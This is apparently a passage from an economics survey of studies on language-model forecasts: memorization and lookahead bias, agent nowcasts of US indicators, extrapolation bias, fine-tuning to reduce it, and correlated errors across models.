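For the current quarter, the results were mixed and mostly not statistically significant. From one to four quarters ahead, the simulated panel was generally more accurate than the human one. Four quarters ahead, it missed the three-month Treasury bill rate by an average of 1.15 percentage points, against 1.21 for the humans, and was closer in 60% of the surveys. For real GDP and unemployment, it was closer in 63% to 81% of surveys.

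The researchers then removed inputs from the prompt to see which ones mattered. The ranges cover the different forecast horizons:

| Inputs left in the prompt | Increase in the average miss on real GDP |
|---|---|
| Real-time data and past SPF medians | 4% to 15% |
| Past SPF medians only | 8% to 37% |
| None | 53% to 757% |

The biographies contributed little, and removing them caused no statistically significant loss for most variables. The past medians contributed most, so a simulated panel of this kind depends on the survey it imitates. The best machine forecasts of earnings similarly started from a human forecast and corrected it. Hansen and colleagues recommend using such models alongside human forecasters, not in place of them.

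Smaller forecast errors do not prove that the model dropped the human bias. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve held short-term interest rates near zero until 2015. The professionals' four-quarter-ahead forecasts showed rates rising during that period, while the simulated panel's forecasts stayed near zero until the Fed began to raise rates. The model may have avoided a human error, but GPT-4o mini's training text also covered those years, and a model that had learned that rates stayed near zero would have produced the same forecasts.

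The researchers also ran the simulation on 2024, which the training data did not cover. For that year, the median human forecast often beat the median simulated one. The best simulated forecaster generally beat the best human, but picking the best of several dozen forecasters after the fact favors lucky ones, especially over four quarters. There is too little data to draw firm conclusions from either result, but the simulation no longer had the clear advantage it showed in earlier years.

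### Telling a forecast from a memory

The simplest precaution against a language model's memory of later data is to tell it in the prompt to use nothing after a certain date, as Hansen and colleagues did. The model may not be able to comply, because it has no index of when it learned each fact. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which such instructions failed to keep models from using later data.

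Some researchers check the instruction with a fake-date test, in which they tell the model that it is, say, January 2020 and ask about a famous later event, such as the COVID-19 pandemic or the result of a presidential election. If the model answers as if it did not know, they conclude that the instruction works. Alam and colleagues point out that famous events are the easiest for a model to recognise and leave out. The inflation rate for an ordinary month is much harder to recognise as coming from the future. Alam and colleagues cite *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a Federal Reserve Board paper, as one of the studies that document perfect recall of published data.

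In a recall test, researchers ask a model for the actual figure instead of a forecast. Hansen and colleagues did this for every quarter. GPT-4o mini's errors in recalling real GDP were 38 times as large as its errors in forecasting the current quarter, even after the researchers removed extreme answers. Because the model recalled the figures so badly, they conclude that it was forecasting rather than recalling.

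This rules out a model that looks up the answer and copies it, but it does not rule out vaguer knowledge. Someone who could not state real GDP for the second quarter of 2009 within a trillion dollars may still know that a deep recession ended that summer. Combined with accurate recent data, that is enough to improve a forecast. Real GDP is a hard test of memory in any case, because statisticians revise its level and change the base year, so the training text contains several different numbers for the same quarter.

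Faria e Castro and Leibovici (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts*, used Google's PaLM to forecast inflation for 2019 to 2023. PaLM's forecasts had lower squared errors than the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) in most years and at almost all horizons. They also returned more slowly to 2%, the Federal Reserve's inflation target, which made them more accurate in 2021 and 2022, when inflation stayed high for longer than most economists had predicted. PaLM could have given less weight to the target than professionals do, or its training data could have described the surge, in which case even vague knowledge of it might have helped. Because the forecasts are what Faria e Castro and Leibovici call "in-sample", they can't show that PaLM had removed a human error.

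Another approach is to compare results before and after the knowledge cutoff, the date when the training data end. Bybee's test on fresh articles works this way. But developers do not always state the cutoff clearly, and they may update a model after releasing it. Alam and colleagues found that OpenAI gave two cutoffs for GPT-4 Turbo, April 2023 in its launch announcement and December 2023 on its developer pages.

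Chaudhry suggests a statistical correction for studies of the past. The researcher starts with a set of small language models, each trained only on text up to a certain date. She turns each article into a list of numbers using the model whose cutoff suits the article's date, predicts the large model's answers from those numbers, and keeps only the predicted part. In principle, that part contains no information from after the article's date.

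### The same prompt in the past and in real time

The surest way to test a language model's forecasts is to collect them before the outcomes are known. Every hour from 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025, Alam and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for US inflation in the current month and each of the next twelve. In October 2025, they sent the same prompt but used pretend dates, as earlier studies had done, from January 2019 to April 2024. For comparison, they used the Cleveland Fed's nowcasts, which are estimates of inflation for the current or just-ended period made before the official release.

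GPT-4 Turbo's nowcasts for the simulated past, up to April 2023, followed inflation closely through the surge and the decline, with a slight lag. They were competitive with the Cleveland Fed's, though less accurate. In real time they drifted away from both actual inflation and the Cleveland Fed's estimates, and the Cleveland Fed's lead was much larger, even though inflation was much steadier in those months and should have been easier to predict. The forecasts for later months changed little when inflation changed, and they were more scattered from one query to the next.

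The nowcasts began to deteriorate between May 2023 and April 2024. The researchers asked about those months with the same pretend-date prompt, and on the same two days in October 2025, as they did for the earlier years. The main difference is that these months came after the cutoff given in OpenAI's launch announcement, so the earlier accuracy was largely recall.

It is harder to say whether the staleness is underreaction. A forecaster who ignores available news is underreacting, but this prompt contained only the date and an example of the answer format, with no recent inflation data. A model working from text that ended a year earlier has little news to react to. ChatMacro is strong evidence against taking GPT-4 Turbo's performance in the simulated past at face value, but it doesn't show how a model would forecast if it could look up current figures.

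### Four agents against the Bloomberg consensus

*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four language-model agents that decide for themselves what to search for on the web: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a larger and a smaller Qwen3 model from Alibaba. Each agent produced hourly nowcasts of 16 US indicators before every official release between December 2025 and early May 2026. Because the figures had not yet been released, the agents could not recall them.

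The main comparison is with the Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast of the economists whom Bloomberg surveys before each release. Averaging 16 indicators with different units is awkward, so the researchers weighted each miss by how much it matters to the stock market. They measured how S&P 500 futures had moved in the minutes around past releases when a figure differed from the consensus. An agent that nowcasts a higher figure than the consensus is in effect predicting a surprise, and hence a market move. The score compares its squared errors in predicting those moves with those of the consensus, which always predicts no surprise:

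$$\text{score} = \frac{SS_{\text{cons}} - SS_{\text{model}}}{SS_{\text{cons}} + SS_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $SS$ is the sum of squared errors. A score of 0 means the model was as accurate as the consensus, and a positive score means it was more accurate. The table converts the scores into the difference in squared error. The last column is the share of market movement whose direction the model predicted correctly, where guessing would give 0.5. ARIMA is a standard statistical method that predicts a series from its own past values.

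| Forecaster | Score | Squared error against the consensus | Direction right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.004 | 1% lower | 0.572 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.028 | 6% higher | 0.388 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.029 | 6% higher | 0.430 |
| ARIMA | −0.118 | 27% higher | above 0.5 |
| Qwen3-80B | −0.122 | 28% higher | 0.567 |

GPT-5's lead over the consensus is not statistically significant, and the ranking depends on which nowcast is used. When the researchers used each agent's median nowcast from the day before the release instead of its last one, Qwen3-235B ranked ahead of GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to −0.132.

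The agents did better on some parts of the economy than others. GPT-5 scored +0.057 on production and Qwen3-235B +0.060 on housing. In the February and March data, all four agents' forecasts close to release beat the consensus on job growth, producer prices and a survey of service companies. The agents can update their forecasts until the last hour, while the consensus may be several days old.

Zhao and colleagues also simulated hourly $1 bets on the prediction market Polymarket, each on the range that contained the forecaster's latest nowcast. All four agents made money on first-quarter GDP, and three of them beat the Atlanta Fed's nowcast. On the CPI, bets that followed the Cleveland Fed's nowcast returned 91.5% and those that followed the consensus returned 44.2%, while GPT-5 lost 40.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 72%. The 375 CPI bets all depended on two published numbers, and the GDP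 bets depended on one, so these results are weaker evidence than the number of bets suggests.

### The errors the agents shared

The CPI, retail sales and the Fed's preferred price index (PCE) account for 87% of the average agent's shortfall against the consensus. The agents had little room to beat the consensus on inflation. It missed the CPI by at most 0.1 percentage point in four of the five months and was exactly right on PCE inflation in four of five. When the consensus is that accurate, almost any departure from it makes a forecast worse.

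The CPI for March 2026 was a real test, because energy prices had jumped. Annual inflation rose to 3.3%, after a February figure of about 2.4%. The table gives each agent's typical nowcast in the week before a batch of relevant news on 8 April, and its last one before the release on 10 April:

| Agent | Median, 2 to 7 April | Last nowcast | Final miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.50% | 3.30% | 0.00 |
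| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.65% | 3.42% | +0.12 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.10% | 3.20% | −0.10 |
| Qwen3-80B | 2.65% | 2.70% | −0.60 |

In early April, three of the four agents' forecasts were typically at least 0.65 points too low. The Cleveland Fed's nowcast, which uses daily oil and gasoline prices, was in the correct range of 2.8% or more for every simulated bet on the March figure. So that week the three agents underreacted to public news that a simple model had used.

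On 8 April the government reported a larger fall in gasoline stocks than analysts had expected, and the Federal Reserve published minutes that warned of higher inflation. GPT-5's inflation nowcast jumped that day, and its final estimate was exactly right. Qwen3-80B's nowcast barely moved and stayed close to core inflation, which excludes food and energy and was 2.6%.

Qwen3-235B made the opposite mistake a month earlier. When oil prices jumped, it raised its nowcast for February, although the shock came too late to affect that month's prices. It also kept its unemployment nowcast at 3.9% for two months while the actual rate was 4.3% to 4.4%. Because the nowcast stayed fixed despite contrary data on the web, it may have come from the training text. If so, memorized data can make forecasts of the present less accurate, in addition to making forecasts of the past look better than they should.

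All four agents also missed sharp reversals. The three clearest cases, in monthly percentage changes:

| Forecaster | Durable goods orders, February | Industrial production, March | Retail sales, March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figure | −1.4 | −0.5 | +1.7 |
| Bloomberg consensus | −1.2 | +0.1 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5 | −0.50 | +0.30 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.25 | +0.19 | +0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.50 | +0.20 | +0.60 |
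| Qwen3-80B | +0.89 | +0.15 | +0.60 |

In each column the four agents err in the same direction, so averaging their forecasts does not help much. Their average for retail sales is 0.55, which is 1.15 points too low, while the consensus was 0.3 too low. Zhao and colleagues attribute the misses to smoothing, in which the nowcasts stay close to the recent trend and miss the turn. That resembles extrapolation, but the agents did not get these errors from professional economists, who foresaw most of the fall in durable goods orders and most of the jump in retail sales. The exception was industrial production, for which the consensus also predicted growth.

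The researchers checked whether the agents were copying published forecasts, which would have been a direct way to inherit their errors. Although the prompt included an instruction to look for expert consensus, the agents' nowcasts did not move towards the Bloomberg consensus as the release approached, and the last nowcast differed from it by a median of 0.42 standard deviations of a typical surprise. Day-to-day changes in the agents' nowcasts were almost uncorrelated with changes in the consensus and in the Fed's nowcasts. GPT-5's large revisions did not cluster around the Fed's updates either.

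In its explanations of its nowcasts for June to August 2026, GPT-5 often departs from its own calculations, which looks like a human habit. The researchers could compare a calculation with the final forecast in 604 explanations, and the two differed in 69.5% of them. In one case the model calculated a level for GDP and then lowered it, citing "mixed signals". Bianchi and colleagues found that professional forecasters put too much weight on their own judgement. It is unclear whether GPT-5's adjustments improve or worsen its forecasts, and a model's account of its reasoning may not describe how it produced the number.

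### Smaller departures from the consensus

In July and August 2026 Zhao and colleagues tried two other designs with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Adding a financial-analysis tool made no significant difference. The other design used three agents, one to research each figure, another to check it independently, and a third to reconcile their findings. The team scored +0.020, compared with −0.080 for the model alone.

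The difference lies mostly in how far each forecaster departs from the consensus. Let $\kappa$ be the size of the market moves a model predicts relative to the actual ones, and let $\phi$ be the correlation between the two. The model's squared error, as a multiple of the consensus's, is then

$$1 + \kappa^2 - 2\kappa\phi$$

This is below 1, meaning the model beats the consensus, only if $\kappa$ is positive and smaller than $2\phi$. The team had $\kappa = 0.10$ and $\phi = 0.25$, which gives 0.96. The single model had $\kappa = 0.34$ and a correlation of −0.08, so it would have done better by repeating the consensus. It got the direction of the surprise right only 38% of the time, and the surprises it predicted were on average about 55% larger than the real ones, which is a form of overreaction. The team's third agent usually had two estimates to reconcile, and a compromise between them tends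 to be closer to the consensus than the more extreme estimate is.

GPT-5, working alone as it had in the winter, scored −0.118 over about a month of releases. The team scored better over the same weeks, but the difference is not statistically significant.

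## Trend-following in language models' forecasts, and training it out

Overreaction in real forecasts is hard to measure because nobody knows exactly how far a sensible forecaster should have raised an inflation forecast on a given day's news. In a laboratory, researchers can generate new series themselves, so they know the best possible forecast for every period, and a language model can't have memorized the numbers.

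### Forecasting a random series

Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, designed such a task for people. They recruited about 207 participants online and showed each one a graph of 40 past values. The participant forecast the next two values, saw the next one appear on the graph, and forecast again, for 40 rounds. Every series followed the same kind of rule:

$$x_t = \rho\, x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

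Here $\rho$ is the persistence, the share of the current value that carries over to the next period, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a new random shock with a standard deviation of 20. Each participant got one of six values of $\rho$. When $\rho$ is 0, the series is pure noise and the best forecast is the long-run average of 0. When $\rho$ is 1, the series is a random walk, in which every shock is permanent and the best forecast is the latest value. If $\rho$ is 0.6 and the latest value is 30, the best forecast for the next period is $0.6 \times 30 = 18$.

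Perceived persistence can be measured by how much forecasts move with the latest value. Someone whose forecasts average half the latest value acts as if $\rho$ were 0.5. The participants overestimated persistence, and did so most for the least persistent series, so they overreacted most to pure noise. Their longer-term forecasts were more biased than their short-term ones, and telling them more about the rule made no difference.

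In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) gave six language models charts of such series. In the January 2026 draft, the three models they class as smaller (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) overstated persistence as people do, again mostly for the least persistent series. The three larger ones (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) came close to the truth in forecasts one period ahead. The larger models also did better on ten classic psychology questions that test for errors in beliefs, such as neglecting sample size. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro two.

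The larger models did well at short horizons, but five periods ahead they too overstated persistence. A mistake about persistence compounds over time. If 60% of a shock survives each period, 8% remains after five periods, but a forecaster who thinks 80% survives expects 33% to remain. Telling the larger models that the series followed a fixed rule of the form above should have helped, but it made even their one-period forecasts more biased.

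The sorting by size is also partly guesswork, because OpenAI doesn't publish its models' sizes. GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4 and scored slightly higher on a standard test of general knowledge, so the evidence that size helps comes mainly from the Claude and Gemini pairs.

### One fixed rule can look human

In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan found that Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model, also overreacted most when forecasting the least persistent series. The error-on-revision coefficient was −0.456 for pure noise and rose steadily to −0.260 for a random walk. They set the model to give its most probable answer every time, so random variation between answers does not explain the negative coefficients.

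The wording of the question might affect the forecasts. The researchers gave Qwen3-32B the numbers as text and asked how much the series would change, to mimic how people anchor on the last point of a graph. A model that answers "no change" is predicting that the series will stay at its latest value. That is the right forecast for a random walk, but for pure noise it treats a shock as permanent when it disappears immediately.

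Qwen3-32B's forecasts look much like this. On pure noise, where they should not have varied, their standard deviation was 18.9, almost as large as the series' 20. A forecaster who always repeats the latest value would have a coefficient of −0.5 on pure noise, close to the model's −0.456. On a random walk, the same forecaster would have a coefficient of 0. The model's was −0.260 because it also predicted changes, which are unpredictable in a random walk.

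The model's bias varies across the series much as people's does, but this is weak evidence that the model inherited the bias from people. Any forecaster that applies one fixed rule to every series will overreact most where persistence is lowest, even if it has never been trained on human writing.

### Ranking stocks by past returns

*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on real stocks. The test used 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a website that closed in 2018, where people ranked ten stocks by expected performance over the next week. GPT-4o received the previous 12 weekly returns of each contest's ten stocks, without names or dates, and ranked the stocks too.

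The table shows how many places higher a stock ranked if its return in a given week had been 10 percentage points higher. The last column gives the effect on the stock's actual return in the week being forecast. The figures come from a 2024 draft by Chen, Green and colleagues.

| Week of the past return | People's ranking | GPT-4o's ranking | Actual next return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | +1.3 | +3.9 | no reliable effect |
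| One week earlier | +0.2 | +0.3 | lower |
| Two weeks earlier | +0.2 | +0.2 | lower |
| Three weeks earlier | +0.3 | +0.1 (not significant) | lower |

Shares that had done well in recent weeks tended to do slightly worse afterwards, a pattern called short-term reversal. Both the people and GPT-4o forecast the opposite, and both sets of rankings were negatively related to the returns that followed. GPT-4o put three times as much weight on the latest week as people did, but it was given only past returns, while the people could also read the news.

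The weights GPT-4o put on past returns changed little when Chen and colleagues added accounting and market data to the prompt, or when they described the same numbers as changes in cash flow. When they replaced the numbers with price charts, the weights were smaller but still largest for the most recent weeks. To check for lookahead bias, they built new contests from returns in March to November 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended. The weight on the latest return was 25.6 in these contests and 23.3 in similar ones from 2023, so memory of the outcomes doesn't explain the result.

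The researchers also gave GPT-4o 12 monthly returns of the S&P 500 and asked whether the stock market would rise or fall over the next six months. Its answers again gave extra weight to the latest month's return, as individual investors do in a long-running survey. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1-preview extrapolated to a similar degree.

They then replaced the real returns with simulated ones. In some series a good month usually followed a good month (a correlation of 0.9 between one month and the next), in others a good month usually followed a bad one (−0.9), and in the rest the months were uncorrelated. The weight on the latest month was 6.6 when the correlation was 0.9, 6.4 when it was zero and 5.9 when it was −0.9. GPT-4o thus applied almost the same rule to all the series, much as Qwen3-32B seems to have done. Twelve values are too few to estimate the correlation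 precisely, but a series with a correlation of −0.9 visibly swings up and down.

GPT-4o's forecasts differ from people's in some details. People in the contests reacted more strongly to losses than to gains, whereas GPT-4o reacted more strongly to recent gains. Charts of returns led GPT-4o to higher expectations than charts of prices did, whereas they had led people to lower expectations in an earlier experiment.

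### Optimism and narrow ranges

Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4o up to ten years of monthly returns for randomly chosen stocks and months between 1926 and 2023. They asked for the next month's expected return and its 10th and 90th percentiles. The forecasts averaged 2.0%, compared with 1.38% for the past returns in the prompt and 1.12% for the next month's actual returns. Across the 485 usable answers, the forecasts were significantly higher than the past returns, but monthly returns are so noisy that the gap between forecast and actual returns is not statistically significant. Fewer than 1% of the forecasts were negative.

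The forecasts were extremely optimistic over longer horizons. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for the average monthly return over the next ten years, its answers averaged 4.11%, which compounds to about 62% a year.

GPT-4o's ranges should have contained 80% of the actual returns, but they contained only 69.3%. Using the 10th and 90th percentiles of past returns would have captured 78.0%. Of the actual returns, 19.3% were above GPT-4o's range and 11.4% were below it. Although GPT-4o was too optimistic about the average return, it understated how often a stock rises sharply. Chief financial officers did much worse in an earlier survey about the whole market, where only 36% of outcomes fell inside their 80% ranges.

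These errors could affect real portfolios. According to notes of a talk by Green published by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026), 57% of investors use AI for stock research, and about a third of those use it for final buy or sell decisions.

Language models do better when the input is news. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) gave GPT-4 headlines from after its training cutoff. Its scores matched the direction of the market's first reaction on about 90% of days, although nobody could have traded on that first move. The scores also predicted the later price drift, especially for small companies and bad news. Larger models generally forecast better, and profits from trading on the forecasts shrank as more investors adopted language models. Every trader already has past returns, so a model can add little to them, but the market may take days to absorb a headline.

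### Asking the model to be rational

The simplest remedy would be an instruction in the prompt. Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that telling GPT-4o it was a sophisticated hedge fund investor had a negligible effect. In the later draft, they tried several additions to the question about the whole market, where the weight on the latest month was 9.17 without them. Telling GPT-4o to pick a suitable model lowered the weight to 7.61. The most effective prompt, which summarized research showing that investors extrapolate and are usually wrong to do so, cut it by about a third, to 6.21. General instructions to avoid human biases did little.

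Gao, Jiang and Yan tested two prompts on Qwen3-32B. One told it that it was a rational investor, and the other defined extrapolation bias and warned against it. The last column shows how much the model raised its forecast of a stock's next monthly return for each point of return last month:

| Prompt | Coefficient, pure noise | Coefficient, random walk | Weight on last month's stock return |
|---|---|---|---|
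| Basic question | −0.456 | −0.260 | 0.394 |
| "Rational investor" | −0.472 | −0.255 | 0.430 |
| Warning about extrapolation | −0.438 | −0.150 | 0.234 |

The rational-investor prompt made no real difference on the artificial series and slightly increased the extrapolation on stocks. The warning helped more, particularly with stocks, but it didn't make the forecasts more useful. Stocks with higher forecast returns still tended to have lower actual returns.

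Bini and colleagues found that a similar instruction helped slightly on their psychology questions. Averaged over 12 models, it raised the share of rational answers by 4.3% for questions about preferences and 3.3% for questions about beliefs. They did not try it on the random series. Adding a summary of a famous paper on human errors in judging risk, with an instruction to avoid those errors, reduced rational answers on the related questions by about 29%.

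Prompts can easily make a model extrapolate more. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, told four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to act as an investor who believes that trends persist. The extrapolation coefficient rose as high as 0.88, so after a return 10 points above average, the model forecast that the next would be 8.8 points above average. In a simulated market, agents with this coefficient made prices first follow trends and then reverse. When the prompt described a rational investor, the models showed less bias than people on several other measures, such as fear of losses, but no prompt in these studies removed the models' extrapolation.

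### Fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. In alignment, developers train it further on example answers and human ratings so that it follows instructions. Prompting the finished model changes only its input. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on pairs of questions and correct answers, which changes its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

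Qwen3-32B has 32 billion parameters. Adjusting all of them takes hundreds of gigabytes of memory on specialised chips and can damage abilities that have nothing to do with forecasting. Gao, Jiang and Yan therefore used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them. Much of a language model consists of large tables of numbers, called weight matrices, that transform one list of numbers into another. If $W_0$ is such a matrix and $x$ is its input, LoRA changes the output from $W_0x$ to

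$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices. $A$ compresses the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands those back to full length. Suppose $W_0$ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, or 16 million numbers. If $r$ is 16, $A$ and $B$ have 64,000 numbers each, so training adjusts 128,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many as $W_0$ has. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the model behaves as before until training begins. After training, the researchers add $BA$ to $W_0$, so the model runs as fast as it did originally.

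For the artificial series, the training set contained about 30,000 forecasts, made from 128 random series at each of the six levels of persistence. The correct answer for each was the best possible forecast. Nobody knows the best possible forecast for stocks, so there the answers were the actual next-month returns of S&P 500 companies from 2001 to 2011. In both cases the researchers stopped training when results on separate data stopped improving. The procedure cost a few hundred dollars.

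### More accurate on artificial series

After fine-tuning, the error-on-revision coefficient on new series ranged from −0.073 for pure noise to −0.027 for a random walk, and none of the six coefficients was statistically significant. The overreaction seems to be gone, but forecasts can still be inaccurate when the coefficient is near zero.

The paper reports no average forecast error, but it does give the standard deviations of the forecasts, which allow a rough check. They show how much the forecasts moved about, and theory shows how much they should have:

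| Persistence | Series itself | Best one-period forecast | Qwen3-32B before | Qwen3-32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0 | 18.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 20.4 | 4.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.4 | 21.8 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.6 | 25.0 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 14.8 |
| 0.8 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 25.9 |

Before training, the forecasts varied about as much as the series at every level. After training, they varied by roughly the right amount at each level, so the model must have been telling the series apart. For pure noise, varying less made the forecasts more accurate, because any movement in them adds to the mean squared error, which can't fall below 400, the variance of the shocks. The error fell from about 757 (400 + 18.9²) before training to 416 after.

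The forecasts two periods ahead improved much less. On pure noise they should also have been 0, but after training their standard deviation was still 12.1, and they were too high by 6 on average, twice as much as before. This affects the coefficient because if the earlier, two-period forecast is mostly noise, so is the revision, which then predicts little. If the two kinds of forecast were unrelated, their variances would imply a coefficient of about −16/(16 + 146), or −0.10. The reported figure is −0.073. If the two-period forecasts had been perfect, the same one-period forecasts would have given a coefficient of −1.

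So the coefficient on pure noise is insignificant in large part because the two-period forecasts are bad. The table is better evidence that the training worked, but only on series similar to those used in training. The test series were new, but they had the same six levels of persistence, average and size of shock as the training series. Testing the model on a series with a different average, or one that alternates between high and low, would show whether it had learned to estimate persistence in general.

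### Less extrapolation on stocks

On S&P 500 stocks from 2016 to 2024, fine-tuning changed the weight the model's forecasts put on last month's return from 0.394 to −0.120, so the model went from following trends to predicting reversals. Actual returns reversed slightly over those years, with a weight of −0.048 that is only marginally significant. The fine-tuned model is much closer to the actual weight than the original, but it predicts reversals two and a half times as strong as the real ones.

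Fine-tuning also made the forecasts slightly more informative. When the original model forecast a return one point higher, the actual return was 0.074 points lower on average. After fine-tuning, it was 0.136 points higher. For an ideal forecast, it would be one point higher. The fine-tuned forecasts explain about 0.1% of the variation in returns, a small share even for monthly stock returns, which are hard to predict. Both estimates compare each stock with its own average over the whole period, which an investor could not have known in advance. Without that adjustment, the relation for the two prompts was no longer significant, and the researchers do not report a result for the fine-tuned model.

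Fine-tuning also made the model far too optimistic. Its average forecast rose from 1.1% a month, which matched the average actual return, to 2.9%, which compounds to about 41% a year. A rough calculation from the published averages, standard deviations and slopes gives a typical miss (the square root of the mean squared error) of about 10.1 percentage points before fine-tuning and 9.3 after it. Most of that improvement comes from forecasts that vary less. Forecasting zero for every stock in every month would have predicted the size of returns better than the fine-tuned model did, with a typical miss of about 9.0 points.

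Gao, Jiang and Yan interpret the negative weights as a sign that the model has learned how returns actually behave. But it may have learned only how they behaved from 2001 to 2011, the years of its training data, which included the aftermath of the dot-com crash and the 2008 financial crisis. If reversals were stronger then, the model would have carried that strength into its forecasts for a calmer decade, whereas a rational forecaster would predict a reversal only as far as the evidence supported one. A researcher could distinguish these possibilities by fine-tuning the model on different decades to see whether the weight changes with the decade, or by giving the stock-trained model a series in which trends persist. The case for general learning is stronger on the artificial series, where the right answers came from theory and covered all six levels of persistence.

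### Where the bias might come from

Researchers have proposed several sources for the extrapolation, all conjectural. Gao, Jiang and Yan point first to pretraining text, which includes a great deal of financial journalism, analysts' reports and investor forums, where writers often assume that a company doing well will continue to do well. Chen and colleagues take a similar view. When they asked GPT-4o to explain its market forecasts, it mostly cited recent positive returns and momentum, as a market commentator might. GPT-4o extrapolates even though, when asked directly, it can list extrapolation among investors' biases and summarize the research on short-term reversals.

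The bias may come from how models continue number sequences in general, rather than mainly from commentary about shares. GPT-4o extrapolated just as much when the researchers relabelled the returns as cash flows, and the smaller models and Qwen3-32B overreacted to series with no financial meaning.

Human feedback is the second possible cause. Gao, Jiang and Yan suggest that the people who rate answers during alignment may extrapolate themselves and reward answers that do the same. Bini and colleagues conjecture instead that feedback makes a model's preferences, such as its attitude to risk, more human, while more data and computing power make its beliefs more accurate. All three teams tested finished chat models, so they can't tell what each stage of training contributed. Running the random-series task on the same model before and after alignment would help. Fine-tuning can correct an error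 whatever caused it, so its success doesn't identify the cause.

A third possibility is that repeating the latest value is generally a sensible habit. Prices, populations and temperatures usually change little from one reading to the next, so a model trained on a wide range of text might reasonably start by assuming that a series is persistent. A good forecaster would drop that assumption as contrary evidence built up. But when Chen and colleagues doubled the history they gave GPT-4o from 12 weeks to 24, it still put most of the weight on the latest few weeks.

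## How far different models make the same errors

Four language-model agents missed the sharp turns in US data in early 2026 in the same direction, so averaging their forecasts helped little. Averaging helps less when forecasters' errors are more strongly correlated.

### What averaging removes

Suppose $N$ forecasters each make errors with variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two of them have correlation $r$. The variance of the sum of their errors is made up of $N$ variances of $s^2$ and $N(N-1)$ covariances of $rs^2$. Dividing by $N^2$ gives the variance of the average error:

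$$\text{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{(1-r)\,s^2}{N} + r\,s^2$$

When $r$ is positive, each error behaves like the sum of two parts. One part, with variance $(1-r)s^2$, is specific to the forecaster, and averaging over more forecasters shrinks it toward zero. The other part, with variance $rs^2$, is the same for everyone, so averaging does not reduce it, and the variance of the average error cannot fall below $rs^2$.

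The same formula shows how many independent forecasters a correlated group is worth. The average of $N_{\text{eff}}$ independent forecasters has a variance of $s^2/N_{\text{eff}}$. Setting this equal to the expression above and solving gives

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\,r}$$

For ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.70, that is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.70) = 10/7.3, or about 1.4. As $N$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/r$:

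| Correlation of errors | Ten forecasters are worth | A thousand are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The formula covers only the variance of errors. If every forecaster is on average two points too optimistic, the mean of their forecasts is also two points too optimistic on average, even when $r$ is zero.

A high $r$ also doesn't prove that forecasters share a mistake, because the unpredictable part of an event adds the same amount to the error of everyone who forecasts it. Suppose each event is a fair coin flip, coded 1 if it happens and 0 if not, and two forecasters each say 60% or 40% at random, independently of each other. The coin contributes 0.25 to the variance of each error and the forecaster's own mistake contributes 0.01, so their errors correlate at 0.25/0.26, or 0.96, even though their mistakes are unrelated.

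### Three chatbots on 568 questions

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the title and background of 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, so by the formula the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. All three leaned towards "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points. Spiro compares the 0.77 with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among people, though on other tasks.

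The questions dated from 2019 to 2025, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as probably leaked because all three models' forecasts were correct and nearly certain. Without those questions, the correlation was 0.78.

Some of that correlation comes from outcomes that surprised all the models, as in the coin example, and a rough calculation can remove that part. On the unflagged questions, the models' mean squared error was about 0.23 and the Metaculus crowd's was 0.10. If the crowd's error was unavoidable and unrelated to how the models departed from the crowd, the rest of the models' errors still correlate at about 0.6. Most of the agreement therefore seems to be in avoidable errors. Some of it may reflect missing news, since the people on Metaculus could follow events and the models saw only the question.

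Spiro also looked for signs that people had picked up the models' errors. He used 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' later forecasts, but no more than movement towards the truth would explain. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated, and Metaculus users are unusually good forecasters, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary investors.

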